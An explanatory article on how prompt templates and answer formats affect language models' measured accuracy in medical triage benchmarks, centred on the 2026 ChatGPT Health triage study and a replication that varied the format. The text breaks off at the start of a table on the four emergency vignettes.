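# Prompt sensitivity in medical question-answering evaluations: how triage accuracy changes with the prompt template

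## What a triage benchmark measures and what a prompt template contains

Prompt sensitivity is how much a language model's answers, or its measured accuracy, change when someone rewords the prompt or asks for the answer in another form without changing the question. It affects two common kinds of medical test: multiple-choice exam questions, and triage cases, which are short patient descriptions that the model must sort by urgency. The subject drew public attention in February 2026, when *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that OpenAI's consumer health tool had recommended care that was not urgent enough for 52% of emergencies. That figure comes from a single prompt template, which is the fixed text around each case: the instructions, layout, answer options and answer format.

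### Triage scales

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) reports that 94% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. It sets out four questions for a nurse to answer in order. Patients who need an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing, are level 1. Those who are at high risk of getting worse, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress are level 2. For everyone else, the level depends partly on expected workload. The nurse estimates how many kinds of resource the visit will take, counting blood tests as one kind and an X-ray as another, and assigns level 3 for several kinds, level 4 for one and level 5 for none. Finally, the nurse checks vital signs such as heart rate and may move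 the patient to a more urgent level if they are outside the normal range.

Some hospital scales set target waiting times, but the ESI does not. Hong Kong's public hospitals set targets of 0, 10, 30, 120 and 180 minutes for categories 1 to 5, respectively. In *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, Wong and Wong (2026) tested a language model on real triage notes from one of those hospitals.

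A person at home with a new symptom has a different decision to make: whether to seek care at all, where, and how soon. Tests of consumer tools therefore use a scale of advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues used four levels:

- A: stay at home and watch the symptoms
- B: arrange to see a doctor in the coming weeks
- C: be seen by a doctor within 24–48 hours
- D: go straight to the emergency department

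Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, gave language models only three levels: emergency, non-emergency and self-care. Accuracy on one scale is not comparable with accuracy on another, and a scale with fewer levels is easier to get right. In Wong and Wong's test, the model DeepSeek-V3, working from a prompt alone, matched the expert nurses' category in 54% of 236 cases. When Wong and Wong merged the five categories into three, its accuracy rose to just under 70%.

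### Two kinds of error

Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the correct level, and over-triage means recommending more. Under-triage delays the patient's care. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, studied 5,929 patients with one of three dangerous conditions at 21 Californian emergency departments. Among patients bleeding around the brain, those whom nurses had under-triaged waited about 118 minutes for blood-pressure drugs to be ordered, compared with 85 minutes for the others. Among patients with a tear in the wall of the aorta, those under-triaged waited 48 minutes for a beta-blocker order, compared with 31 for the others. For patients with a major heart attack, the delay was less than a minute, probably because these departments quickly run a heart tracing on anyone who might be having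 a heart attack.

Over-triage mostly affects other patients, because it takes up staff and beds and adds to crowding, which is associated with worse outcomes across the department. Nurses still over-triage far more often than they under-triage. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) compared the levels that nurses had assigned in 5.3 million visits with the care those patients went on to need. They estimated that nurses had under-triaged 3.3% of visits and over-triaged 28.9%. Some of this over-triage is surely reasonable, since a careful nurse will rate some patients as too urgent if missing an emergency is a much worse error.

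Plain accuracy counts a missed emergency and an unnecessary doctor's visit as one error each, so two models, or one model under two templates, can have the same accuracy but make errors with very different consequences.

### From vignette to score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with agreed answers. In a triage benchmark, each case is usually a vignette, a short written description of a patient. Clinicians wrote the 60 vignettes in the ChatGPT Health test. Kopka and colleagues instead used 45 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe their symptoms to doctors.

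The researcher places each case inside the template. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) reproduce the template from the ChatGPT Health test in full in their replication, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, and regard it as typical of the field. The case appears under headings such as "About me" and "My situation". The instructions around it are to use only the information in the message, give an explanation of at most 150 words, choose one of the four lettered options provided, and state a confidence figure between 0 and 100%. The last instruction is to choose even if the model would normally ask a question first. These rules for answering make up the answer scaffold.

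The evaluator then has to convert the model's reply into a triage level. With forced choice, where the model must pick one listed option, a short program can look for the letter, but it can miss correct answers written in an unexpected format. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) found that models lost marks this way in early runs of *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks. Small models used unexpected formats most often, but GPT-5.1 also sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt called for a concise answer. The team built a more tolerant grader that accepts the letter, the text of the option, or both.

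A free-text answer, written in the model's own words, has no option letter to score, so an adjudicator, either a person or another model, reads it and assigns a triage level. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two models as adjudicators and averaged their results. They told both to score the main recommendation and ignore contingency advice (what to do if things get worse). The adjudicators disagreed on 11.5% of the free-text answers to patient-style messages.

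The final step is to compare the model's answer with the gold label, the level or range of levels that the benchmark counts as correct. For the ChatGPT Health vignettes, three physicians assigned the labels independently, using published guidelines and their own expertise. They gave half the vignettes a single level and the other half a range of two adjacent levels. If either level in a range counts as correct, a model that picked letters at random would score 25% on the first half and 50% on the second. The physicians agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but a gold label is still an expert judgement about a fictional patient.

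### Exam questions are a different kind of test

Three question sets recur in this literature. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, which has 12,723 English questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each with four options. *MedMCQA* (2022) describes a set of about 194,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, across 21 subjects. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) has 1,000 expert-labelled research questions, which a model must answer yes, no or maybe using a paper's abstract with the conclusion removed.

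*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) distinguishes PubMedQA, which supplies the text needed to answer each question, from MedQA and MedMCQA, which test knowledge from outside the prompt. These datasets are no longer hard for strong models. The best system in the original MedQA paper answered 36.7% of the English questions correctly, while the models that Warner and colleagues tested, including small ones, average 78%.

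A triage answer can be wrong by one level or by three, and in either direction, whereas an exam answer is either right or wrong. In a triage test, the same answer options follow every case, so they are part of the template. In MedQA and MedMCQA, the options change with each question and carry medical content. An experimenter can shuffle or re-letter them without changing that content, but replacing one wrong option with another makes a new question.

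### One case in three templates

In an invented case, a 52-year-old man has a mild fever and a spreading red patch on his shin after a scratch. Suppose the gold label is C, "see a doctor within 24–48 hours."

Structured, with a forced letter:

> Patient: man, 52.
> Symptoms: left shin red and painful after a scratch 3 days ago. Red area coin-sized yesterday, palm-sized today. Walks normally.
> Temperature: 38.1 °C.
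> History: no long-term illness, no regular medication.
> How soon is care needed?
> Choose one letter only. A: stay at home and watch the symptoms. B: arrange to see a doctor in the coming weeks. C: be seen by a doctor within 24–48 hours. D: go straight to the emergency department.

The patient's own words, with a forced letter:

> I'm a 52-year-old man. I scratched my left shin three days ago and now it's red and it hurts. The red patch was the size of a coin yesterday and today it's as big as my palm. I can walk normally. My temperature is 38.1 °C. I don't have any long-term illnesses and I don't take any regular medicines. How soon do I need care?
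> Choose one letter only. A: stay at home and watch the symptoms. B: arrange to see a doctor in the coming weeks. C: be seen by a doctor within 24–48 hours. D: go straight to the emergency department.

The patient's own words, with free text:

> I'm a 52-year-old man. I scratched my left shin three days ago and now it's red and it hurts. The red patch was the size of a coin yesterday and today it's as big as my palm. I can walk normally. My temperature is 38.1 °C. I have no long-term illnesses and take no regular medicines. How soon do I need care?

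| | Structured, forced letter | Own words, forced letter | Own words, free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, injury, spread, pain, walking, temperature, history | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Wording and layout of the case | Headed notes | Running message | Running message |
| Options A to D | Listed | Listed | Absent |
| Form of the answer | One letter | One letter | Prose |
| How the answer becomes a level | Program reads the letter | Program reads the letter | Adjudicator reads the prose |

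The structured version and the version that gives the patient's message and asks for a letter differ only in wording and layout. The free-text version removes the options and the instruction to choose a letter, so an adjudicator has to match the model's answer to a level on the scale. Suppose the model writes that the man should see a doctor today, and should go to the emergency department if he starts shivering. The scale has no level for "today", so the adjudicator has to choose between C, which is too slow, and D, which is too drastic.

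Rewording a case counts as changing the template only if it preserves every clinical fact, which can be hard to ensure. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a language model rewrite the 60 ChatGPT Health vignettes as patient messages, with written instructions not to add or drop facts. A physician checked the rewrites and judged that eight had changed the urgency or the content, and the team replaced them. In one of the eight, the model had added that the patient had no lab results.

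### Four things that can move a score

The prompt template affects triage accuracy, and the clinical content can also matter a good deal. Kopka and colleagues gave five chatbots the same prompt with two sets of 45 vignettes. Average accuracy was 57.8% on vignettes that clinicians had written for earlier studies and 67.6% on patients' own posts. The ranking also changed, with Llama 2 rising from last place to second and Claude 2 falling from third to last. The study's design could not show which feature of the posts was responsible.

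Run-to-run noise is the variation in answers when a researcher sends exactly the same prompt again. It occurs because language models usually choose their words partly at random. In the 2024 study *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages*, ChatGPT sorted the same 150 messages twice and got 140 right each time. But correct answers fell from 49 to 46 on non-urgent messages and rose from 46 to 49 on emergencies, so at least six messages must have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

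Random variation between runs can look like a template effect unless evaluators measure it separately. Warner and colleagues ran each model three times on M-ARC, a small question set, and shuffled the answer options for two of the runs. The best and worst scores were 11 percentage points apart for Grok 4 and 5 apart for GPT-5.1. When the options stayed in the same order, repeated runs still differed by 2 points for Grok 4 and 3 for GPT-5.1. Option order evidently affected Grok 4's score, but chance could account for much of GPT-5.1's gap.

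The scoring step can change the result even when the model's answers stay the same. In a side experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, an early version of the program that read the answers could not handle formatting such as bold type, so it recorded over-triage that had not happened. The team corrected the program and rescored the answers.

Only the effect of the template is prompt sensitivity in the strict sense. Studies often change several of these things at once, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge about their first experiment. Its patient-style condition removed both the requirement to answer with a letter and the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's message. One version of the messages also left out clinical measurements. Their second experiment held the facts fixed and varied the format in smaller steps. But two adjudicators interpreted the prose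 answers while a program read the letters directly, so a difference between free-text and forced-choice results reflects both what the models recommended and how the adjudicators read it.

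## The ChatGPT Health test of January 2026: 960 responses from one template

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a space in ChatGPT for health questions on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later and had 960 responses by 11 January. Five of them collected the responses through the public website on separate computers, starting a new conversation for every prompt so that one case could not affect the next. They could not choose the model or change its settings. The study log lists the model as GPT-5 mini in "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before answering.

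### Sixty vignettes in sixteen versions

The team wrote 30 clinical scenarios, ranging from a sore throat to diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that mainly affects people with type 1 diabetes. Each scenario became two vignettes. One gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results, which the authors call objective data.

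Each of the 60 vignettes then appeared in 16 versions, which combined four two-way choices:

- Race: the message says that the patient is Black, or does not mention race (the authors count these patients as White)
- Gender: man or woman
- Anchoring statement: family or friends have played down the symptoms, or the message has no such remark
- Access barrier: the patient has a problem such as no insurance or no transport, or the message mentions none

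Sixty vignettes in 16 versions make 960 prompts. ChatGPT Health answered each one once, so the data contain no direct measurement of run-to-run noise.

### The template line by line

The template has two forms, one for each kind of vignette. The supplement to the paper prints both, and their lines run in this order:

| Line | Form with objective data | Form without objective data |
|---|---|---|
| Opening request | Asks what "these results" might mean and how urgently to act | Same words |
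| Restriction | Use only the information in this message | Same |
| "About me" | Age, gender, race if Black, any anchoring statement | Same |
| "My situation" | Symptoms, history, vital signs, examination or imaging findings | Symptoms and history |
| "My labs" | Table of results with units and normal ranges | Absent |
| Origin of the results | They have just appeared in the patient's online portal | Absent |
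| Access barrier | One statement, if the version has one | Same |
| Format instruction | Answer in exactly the format that follows | Same |
| Explanation | Plain language, 150 words at most | Same |
| Triage | One letter, A to D | Same |
| Confidence | A figure from 0 to 100% | Same |
| Closing instruction | Choose the best option even if you would normally ask questions | Same |

The first half of the template reads like a message from a well-organised patient, and the second half reads like an exam paper. The version without objective data opens with a question about "these results", although it contains no results. This mismatch may have made no difference, but the team did not test another opening.

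The confidence line did little to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Ramaswamy and colleagues told a reviewer that mean confidence was 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones. Once they compared answers to the same vignette, they found no reliable link between confidence and accuracy.

### Accuracy at each triage level

The main accuracy figures cover the 30 vignettes with a single gold label, which the authors call clear cases. ChatGPT Health chose the right letter in 318 of 480 responses, or 66.2%. Ramaswamy and colleagues break the result down by level:

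| Gold label | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Correct with objective data | Correct without | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | 65.6% | 4.7% | n/a | 64.8% |
| B: doctor in the coming weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 96.9% | 89.1% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 86.2% | 67.5% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 43.8% | 53.1% | 51.6% | n/a |

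The authors describe this as an inverted U, with good accuracy in the middle and poor accuracy at both ends. They suggest that very mild and very urgent cases may be rare in the training data. The pattern is suggestive, but the four levels contain only four, four, five and two scenarios, so one unusual scenario can greatly change a level's accuracy. For example, in one level A scenario a young adult has bright red rectal bleeding, and ChatGPT Health recommended more than home monitoring in 31 of its 32 responses.

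Adding objective data raised accuracy on the clear cases from 54.6% to 77.9%. Most of the gain came from the mildest cases. Without test results, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor in nearly all of these cases. With reassuring results, it recommended staying home in about two thirds of them. In emergencies, under-triage was higher with the objective data (56.2%) than without it (46.9%), but chance could easily produce this difference in such a small sample.

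On the other 30 vignettes, the edge cases, about 96% of responses fell within the two-level range that counts as correct.

### Where the 51.6% comes from

The headline under-triage rate, in the bottom row of the table, is 33 of 64 responses. These responses come from four vignettes based on two scenarios, an asthma attack and DKA.

| Vignette | Under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Asthma, with objective data | 13 of 16 |
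| Asthma, symptoms and history only | 15 of 16 |
| DKA, with objective data | 5 of 16 |
| DKA, symptoms and history only | 0 of 16 |
| Total | 33 of 64 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33. The patient is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours, with only partial relief from four uses of a rescue inhaler. In the fuller version, blood oxygen is 93–94%, blood carbon dioxide is slightly high, and the patient can blow out air at only about 60% of their personal best. ChatGPT Health mostly chose C. In its explanations, it noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and was not straining to breathe, and in several it added that the flare needed prompt attention.

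The DKA patient is 23, thirsty and mildly nauseous, with blood results that meet the diagnostic criteria. ChatGPT Health chose the emergency department in 27 of 32 responses, and all five misses came when the prompt included the blood results. In one of them, it described the pattern as most consistent with early or mild DKA but still chose C. The abstract by Ramaswamy and colleagues mentions DKA and respiratory failure as emergencies that the tool sent to a 24–48-hour evaluation. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that the chatbot did not tell patients with DKA or worsening asthma to go to hospital, but for DKA this was true of about one response in six.

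If the 64 responses were independent, the margin of error around 51.6% would be about ±12 percentage points. But they are far from independent, since the rate is 87.5% for one diagnosis and 15.6% for the other. A third diagnosis could have had almost any rate.

The emergency under-triage rate also depends heavily on how the physicians labelled a few cases. They labelled suspected appendicitis, upper gut bleeding and dangerously high potassium C/D, so a recommendation to see a doctor within 24–48 hours counts as correct. The 24 vignettes with that label produced 384 responses, of which 99.5% were within the range, and none of the 384 counts towards the emergency rate. If the physicians had also labelled the asthma pair C/D, the rate would have been 5 of 32, or about 16%.

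Ramaswamy and colleagues make a case for the stricter label in a note on the asthma answers, citing the raised carbon dioxide, weak breath and low oxygen as signs of approaching respiratory failure. But the symptom-only vignette, which accounted for 15 of the 33 errors, is also labelled D and includes none of those measurements. The physician who audited the scoring for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not agree that the asthma pair had to be D.

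### Four textbook emergencies

A peer reviewer pointed out that four vignettes were a small base for a claim about emergencies. In response, the researchers added four scenarios: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. Each scenario had two vignettes, and each vignette had 16 versions, for 128 more responses. ChatGPT Health chose the emergency department every time.

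Pooling the two sets gives 33 under-triaged responses out of 192, or about 17%. Neither 17% nor 51.6% is a general rate for emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues chose the new scenarios because they were classic presentations, and a different choice would have given a different rate. They also ran the new test on 27 January, more than two weeks after the first, and acknowledge that OpenAI might have changed the model in between. The perfect score on the new test does show that requiring a letter answer and banning questions do not in themselves stop the tool from choosing D.

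According to the study's authors, ChatGPT Health recognises emergencies with unmistakable signs but fails when the danger lies in how the illness is likely to progress. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Ramaswamy says that the tool struggled when the danger was not immediately obvious. In OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, says that the trouble came in more complicated scenarios with an "element of time". This is plausible, and the asthma explanations fit it well. But the tool handled most of the DKA responses correctly, so the evidence for a general weakness with slowly developing emergencies comes mostly from one asthma patient.

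### Why sixteen versions do not test the template

The 960 responses cover 16 conditions, which change facts about the patient or the patient's circumstances but insert them into fixed wording. The instructions, the order of the sections, the four options and the answer format stay the same. A test of prompt sensitivity would need to keep the patient the same and change the template.

Comparing the two forms of the template does not show how the wording of the instructions affects triage either, because the shorter form also removes clinical information. That information sometimes affected whether the site showed a banner with a suicide crisis line, which appears below the answer and is separate from the triage letter. For one patient who had thought of a method of suicide, the banner appeared in all 16 versions without objective data and in none of the 16 with normal laboratory results.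 For another patient, it appeared in all 16 versions with the data and in 7 of 16 without. Across seven such scenarios, Ramaswamy and colleagues found no banner at all for 10 of the 14 vignettes. This is a serious finding about the product, but it concerns the clinical content of the message and a separate safety feature.

The anchoring statement comes closest to a change of wording, because a friend's opinion that the symptoms are minor does not change a blood test result. But the opinion is still part of the patient's story, and a triage nurse might reasonably give it a little weight.

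It had a clear effect in the edge cases. The authors counted how often the model's letter differed from its answer to the unmanipulated version of the same case:

| | Letter changed |
|---|---|
| No anchoring statement | 8 of 240 (3.3%) |
| Anchoring statement | 32 of 240 (13.3%) |

The odds ratio is 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6) in a model that allows for differences between cases. The effect remained significant after the authors corrected for running eight tests. Chance variation between runs and effects of race, gender or access barriers are unlikely explanations, because they would have changed letters in the first row too.

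The direction of the effect is much less clear. Ramaswamy and colleagues report in their abstract that the majority of shifts were toward less urgent care, but that majority was 21 of 40, counting the eight shifts that happened without an anchoring statement. These shifts barely affect accuracy, since a move from D to C in a C/D case is correct before and after. Only three of the 480 edge-case responses fell below the acceptable range.

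Among the clear cases that needed care within 48 hours, anchoring had no significant effect on under-triage, which occurred in 15 of 112 responses with the anchoring statement and 20 of 112 without it. Race, gender and access barriers had no significant effect in either group, but the intervals were wide, and Ramaswamy and colleagues say they cannot rule out a meaningful increase in under-triage for Black patients.

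Adding one remark that contained no new symptom or measurement changed some of the letters. Larger changes, such as removing the letters altogether, would probably affect at least one case, but this experiment cannot show the size or direction of that effect.

### What the reviewers asked

*Nature Medicine* published the study and also released the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. In the first round, the third reviewer asked whether the team had tried other prompts as a sensitivity analysis, and did not think the study's prompts resembled what a real patient would write. The reviewer suggested letting the model answer in its own words and mapping the answers to the four levels, and recommended the example prompts in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations.

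Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had done no such analysis. They had used "one template, zero optimization iterations". They disclosed this in line with TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting guideline for medical studies of language models, and then defended the choice.

Part of the defence was that a forced letter maps onto a triage level in the same way every time, so nobody has to interpret an ambiguous paragraph when scoring. Another part was that earlier studies had used similar formats, and that HealthBench also relies on synthetic scenarios and physicians' categories. Consistent scoring is a real advantage, but it only guarantees that the same answer gets the same mark. The model might still answer differently under a different template.

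The authors also argued that they needed standardised text to isolate the effects of race, gender, anchoring and access barriers. Real patients differ in how they write, how much they write and how much they know about health, and any of these differences could be mistaken for an effect of race or gender. The argument is sound for those four comparisons, because if the template makes the model more cautious across the board, it affects both sides of each comparison and much of the effect cancels out. The 51.6% is an absolute rate under one template, so any effect of the template remains in it.

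Their last argument was that the vignettes were a best case, because the information in them is complete, organised and unambiguous, and a worried person at home will usually supply worse information. The revised paper therefore describes the error rates as likely "a lower bound on real-world performance", meaning that errors in real use would be at least as common. In support, it cites a review by Gong and colleagues in which models scored 84–90% on tests of medical knowledge but only 45–69% on tests closer to practice.

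That gap is large, but it compares different kinds of task, so it is weak evidence about how accuracy changes when the same case is written in tidier or messier words. The study's own data also give some reason to doubt that less complete information must reduce accuracy. In emergencies, the vignettes without objective data produced slightly less under-triage than those with it, and none for DKA. The numbers are too small to show that leaving out information helps.

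More importantly, the argument covers only the case description. A tidy description may well be a best case, but there is no obvious reason why a forced letter, a 150-word limit and a ban on relying on follow-up questions should be one too. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues later varied the answer format, the emergency rate changed a lot. The original authors were more careful in their letter to the first reviewer than in the paper, writing that the direction and size of any difference would need direct testing on natural messages.

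They did accept the reviewer's point about open answers as a limitation, acknowledging in the revised paper that a single letter cannot capture the hedged advice, with several contingencies, that a model might otherwise give. In their reply, they left open-ended answers, graded by clinicians, to future work. Between the two rounds of review they ran 288 more prompts, made up of the 128 for textbook emergencies and 160 for new scenarios about suicidal thoughts. That many prompts would have covered the 64 emergency prompts in four other templates, although clinicians would have had to grade any free-text answers.

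In the second round, the same reviewer wrote that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times", since the 16 versions hardly changed the triage results. The authors agreed, and replied that the 960 responses reflected the design of the experiment rather than 960 independent clinical scenarios. The repetition is still somewhat useful, because 28 misses in 32 asthma responses show that the failure was not a one-off. But the main test has only two scenarios for estimating how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general.

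At this scale, even the choice among the 16 versions affects the results. According to Fraile Navarro and colleagues' reading of the released data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged only one of the four emergency vignettes in the reference version, which describes a White man with no anchoring statement and no access barrier. That was also the only version of the 16 in which it answered the symptom-only asthma case correctly. With one response per prompt, it is impossible to tell whether the other versions changed the model's answer or the reference version's better results were due to chance.

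### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the test's design did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually unfold, and called the result "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". A spokesperson quoted by Medical Economics said the company had built the tool for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions and add context, rather than for a single recommendation from a single prompt. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Health Underestimates Medical Emergencies, Study Finds* (2026) reports a similar objection from the company, which also said that access was still limited to people who had joined a waiting list.

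The objection is right about the test, because the template's last line instructs the model to choose even where it would normally respond with a question, but it does not show that the tool would have done better in conversation. A follow-up question helps the asthma patient only if it is the right question. The fuller vignette already included the oxygen level, the carbon dioxide level and the breathing test result, and the model still chose C in 13 of 16 responses.

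The product has also changed since the test. OpenAI opened the health feature to US adults on the web and iOS on 23 July 2026. Mount Sinai says the team plans to test updated versions and extend the work to children's care, medication safety and languages other than English.

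## The same vignettes under other formats: a replication that reversed its own first finding

Less than three weeks after *Nature Medicine* published the ChatGPT Health test, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) of Macquarie University in Sydney posted *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, a study that varied the template. It reported that language models triaged more accurately when they received ordinary patient messages and could answer in their own words. By October 2026 the researchers had tested this idea on the original 60 vignettes, but free-text answers to patient messages scored worst.

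The October revision has a fourth author, the physician Jialei Sheng, and a more careful title, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. In March the authors thought their results probably understated what the models could do in real use, but they now write that the claim that natural interaction rescues triage "is not supported in general form". They still hold that the answer format changes the score, but now say the change can go in either direction.

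### Seventeen new scenarios

The March experiment used 17 new scenarios instead of the original vignettes. Two language models wrote them under the lead author's direction, and they included an asthma attack and a case of diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA). The team sent the scenarios through APIs to five models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Each scenario came in three wordings: structured clinical notes, a full account in lay language, and a minimal message like one a patient might type in a hurry, usually without measurements. The team sent all three with an exam-style scaffold modelled on the ChatGPT Health test. They also sent the two patient-style wordings without instructions, and used two models to adjudicate the prose answers. They ran every prompt five times on each model tested.

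| Wording | Exam-style scaffold, letter | No scaffold, free text |
|---|---|---|
| Structured notes | 68.0% | Not tested |
| Patient-style, full | 66.1% | 72.0% |
| Patient-style, minimal | 61.2% | 68.1% |
| Both patient-style wordings | 63.6% | 70.1% |

The bottom row shows the result the March paper put forward, a gain of 6.4 percentage points before rounding (p = 0.015). Both figures in that row come from patient-style messages, and the gain appeared when the team removed the instructions, so it is not evidence that patients' language helps. With the scaffold in place, patient wording scored slightly lower than structured notes, though chance could explain that difference (p = 0.098). Compared with the structured notes, which most resemble the original test, the gain is only about 2 points.

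The experiment cannot show what produced the gain, because it removed the letter, the other answering rules and the system prompt, which cast the model as a triage or health assistant, all at once. The structured notes and the minimal messages also differ in clinical content, which affects any comparison between them.

### One asthma case with and without the letter

To find the active ingredient, Fraile Navarro and colleagues took the asthma scenario from their own set and kept its clinical content fixed. They ran it 25 times per model with a forced letter, 25 times with free text, and again with the full set of exam-style instructions. The table shows the share of answers in which each model recommended emergency care:

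| Model | Free text | Forced letter | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 24% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 16% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 0% | 0% |

For the OpenAI and Google models, the differences between forced letter and free text are far too large to be run-to-run noise. A smaller test on the asthma and DKA cases suggests that the forced letter, rather than the other rules, explains the difference. GPT-5.2 was right in 5 of 10 responses at baseline, and still in 5 of 10 when the team added the rule to use only the information in the message, the ban on questions or the 150-word limit. With free text, it was right in all 10.

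This was the March paper's most striking result, and it shows that requiring a letter answer can turn a correct recommendation into an answer scored as a failure. But it concerns one asthma patient, and other results in the same paper show that it carries over poorly to different wordings and cases.

For example, with the minimal wording of the same scenario, all five models chose emergency care in all five runs, even with the scaffold and the forced letter in place. So forcing a letter did not prevent the right answer when the message was shorter.

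Which model did better also depended on the patient case. The team took the symptom-only asthma vignette from the ChatGPT Health test, in its exact template, and ran all 16 versions on two models. GPT-5.2, which had done badly on the team's own asthma case when answering with a letter, chose the emergency department all 16 times. Claude Opus 4.6, which had been perfect on that earlier case, chose it 7 times.

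The March paper already contained a small sign of the reversal. In another check, the team removed the scaffold from one version of the original symptom-only asthma prompt. Two of the five models recommended emergency care with the exact prompt. Without the scaffold, only one of ten responses did, and when the team stripped the prompt further, none did. The paper summarized this check, which also covered DKA, by saying that some models improved and some worsened, but none improved on this asthma vignette.

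### The original 60 vignettes in four formats

The second experiment is much closer to the sensitivity analysis that a referee had asked about in *Nature Medicine*'s *Peer Review File* (2026). It used the original 60 vignettes in their reference version and six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The team gave each model every case in four formats:

- **Original wording, letter:** the exact prompt from the ChatGPT Health test, with its full scaffold.
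- **Original wording, free text:** the same prompt with the scaffold deleted and nothing else changed.
- **Patient wording, free text:** a rewrite as a patient's message, with all the clinical facts kept.
- **Patient wording, letter:** the same rewrite, followed by the four options and an instruction to reply with one letter and nothing else.

Each format ran twice per model, except for the original wording with free text, which ran once. Pooled over the six models, accuracy was:

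| | Letter | Free text | Change with free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 81.8% | 80.6% | −1.2 points |
| Patient wording | 84.4% | 78.7% | −5.7 points |
| Change with patient wording | +2.6 points | −1.9 points | |

Removing the scaffold to leave free text made little difference with the original wording (p = 0.81) but lowered accuracy by 5.7 points with patient wording. The difference between these two free-text effects, the interaction, is 4.5 points. Because the effects of wording and format depend on each other, a summary that says patients' language or free text lowers accuracy is inadequate unless it also states the other condition.

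The two letter formats differ in their rules as well as their wording. The original scaffold calls for an explanation and a confidence figure as well as a letter, while the patient-style version forbids any explanation. The 2.6-point gain in the letter column could therefore come from the patient's language, the shorter set of rules, or both. The comparison within the patient-wording row is cleaner because only the answer instruction differs.

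Missing information lowered accuracy more than any of these format changes. In free text with patient wording, accuracy was 84.7% on vignettes with objective data and 72.6% on those with symptoms and history only. The gap was similar under the original scaffold (86.7% and 76.9%). The mix of errors also differed. Across both adjudicators' labels for the free-text answers, there were 34 under-triage and 76 over-triage judgements on vignettes with objective data, compared with 103 and 94 on symptom-only vignettes.

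In a further trial, the team placed before the patient messages a long instruction to act as an experienced clinician and to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon the patient needs to be seen. On a single run, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0%, the highest accuracy in the paper, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.7%.

### Why the sign changed

The replication contrasts the 6.4-point gain in March with a 3.1-point loss in October, the difference between the exact original prompt (81.8%) and patient wording with free text (78.7%). The patient-wording row is a closer match for the March comparison, because both compare a letter answer with free text on the same patient-style messages. On that reading, the effect of free text went from +6.4 to −5.7 points.

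Fraile Navarro and colleagues give three reasons for the reversal. First, the March scenarios had less detail, and one wording deliberately left out measurements, whereas the October rewrites kept every fact. Second, the March experiment removed the system prompt and the answer format at the same time. Third, and most important in their view, adjudication has to reduce a prose answer to a four-point scale, and much of the free-text deficit arises at that step.

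Adjudication probably explains much of the October deficit, but it cannot explain the reversal alone, because in both experiments models adjudicated the prose answers and the letter answers needed no interpretation. The prose itself differed between the experiments. In the March asthma test, all five models plainly recommended emergency care, which was easy to adjudicate. On the original symptom-only asthma vignette, the prose answers recommended same-day care, which falls between two triage levels.

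The choice of cases therefore matters at least as much as whether the model answers with a letter or in prose. Requiring a letter lowers accuracy when the model would have written "go to the emergency department" but picks a less urgent option from the list. It raises accuracy when the model would have written something between "today" and "now" but picks the more urgent option when forced to choose. A benchmark's average depends on how many cases of each kind it contains.

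### The four emergency vignettes

The next table shows the number of recommendations to go to the emergency department under each of the four formats, for the four vignettes on which the original 51.6% was based. It gives both counts where the two adjudicators differed.

| Vignette | Original wording, letter | Original wording, free text | Patient wording, free text | Patient wording, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
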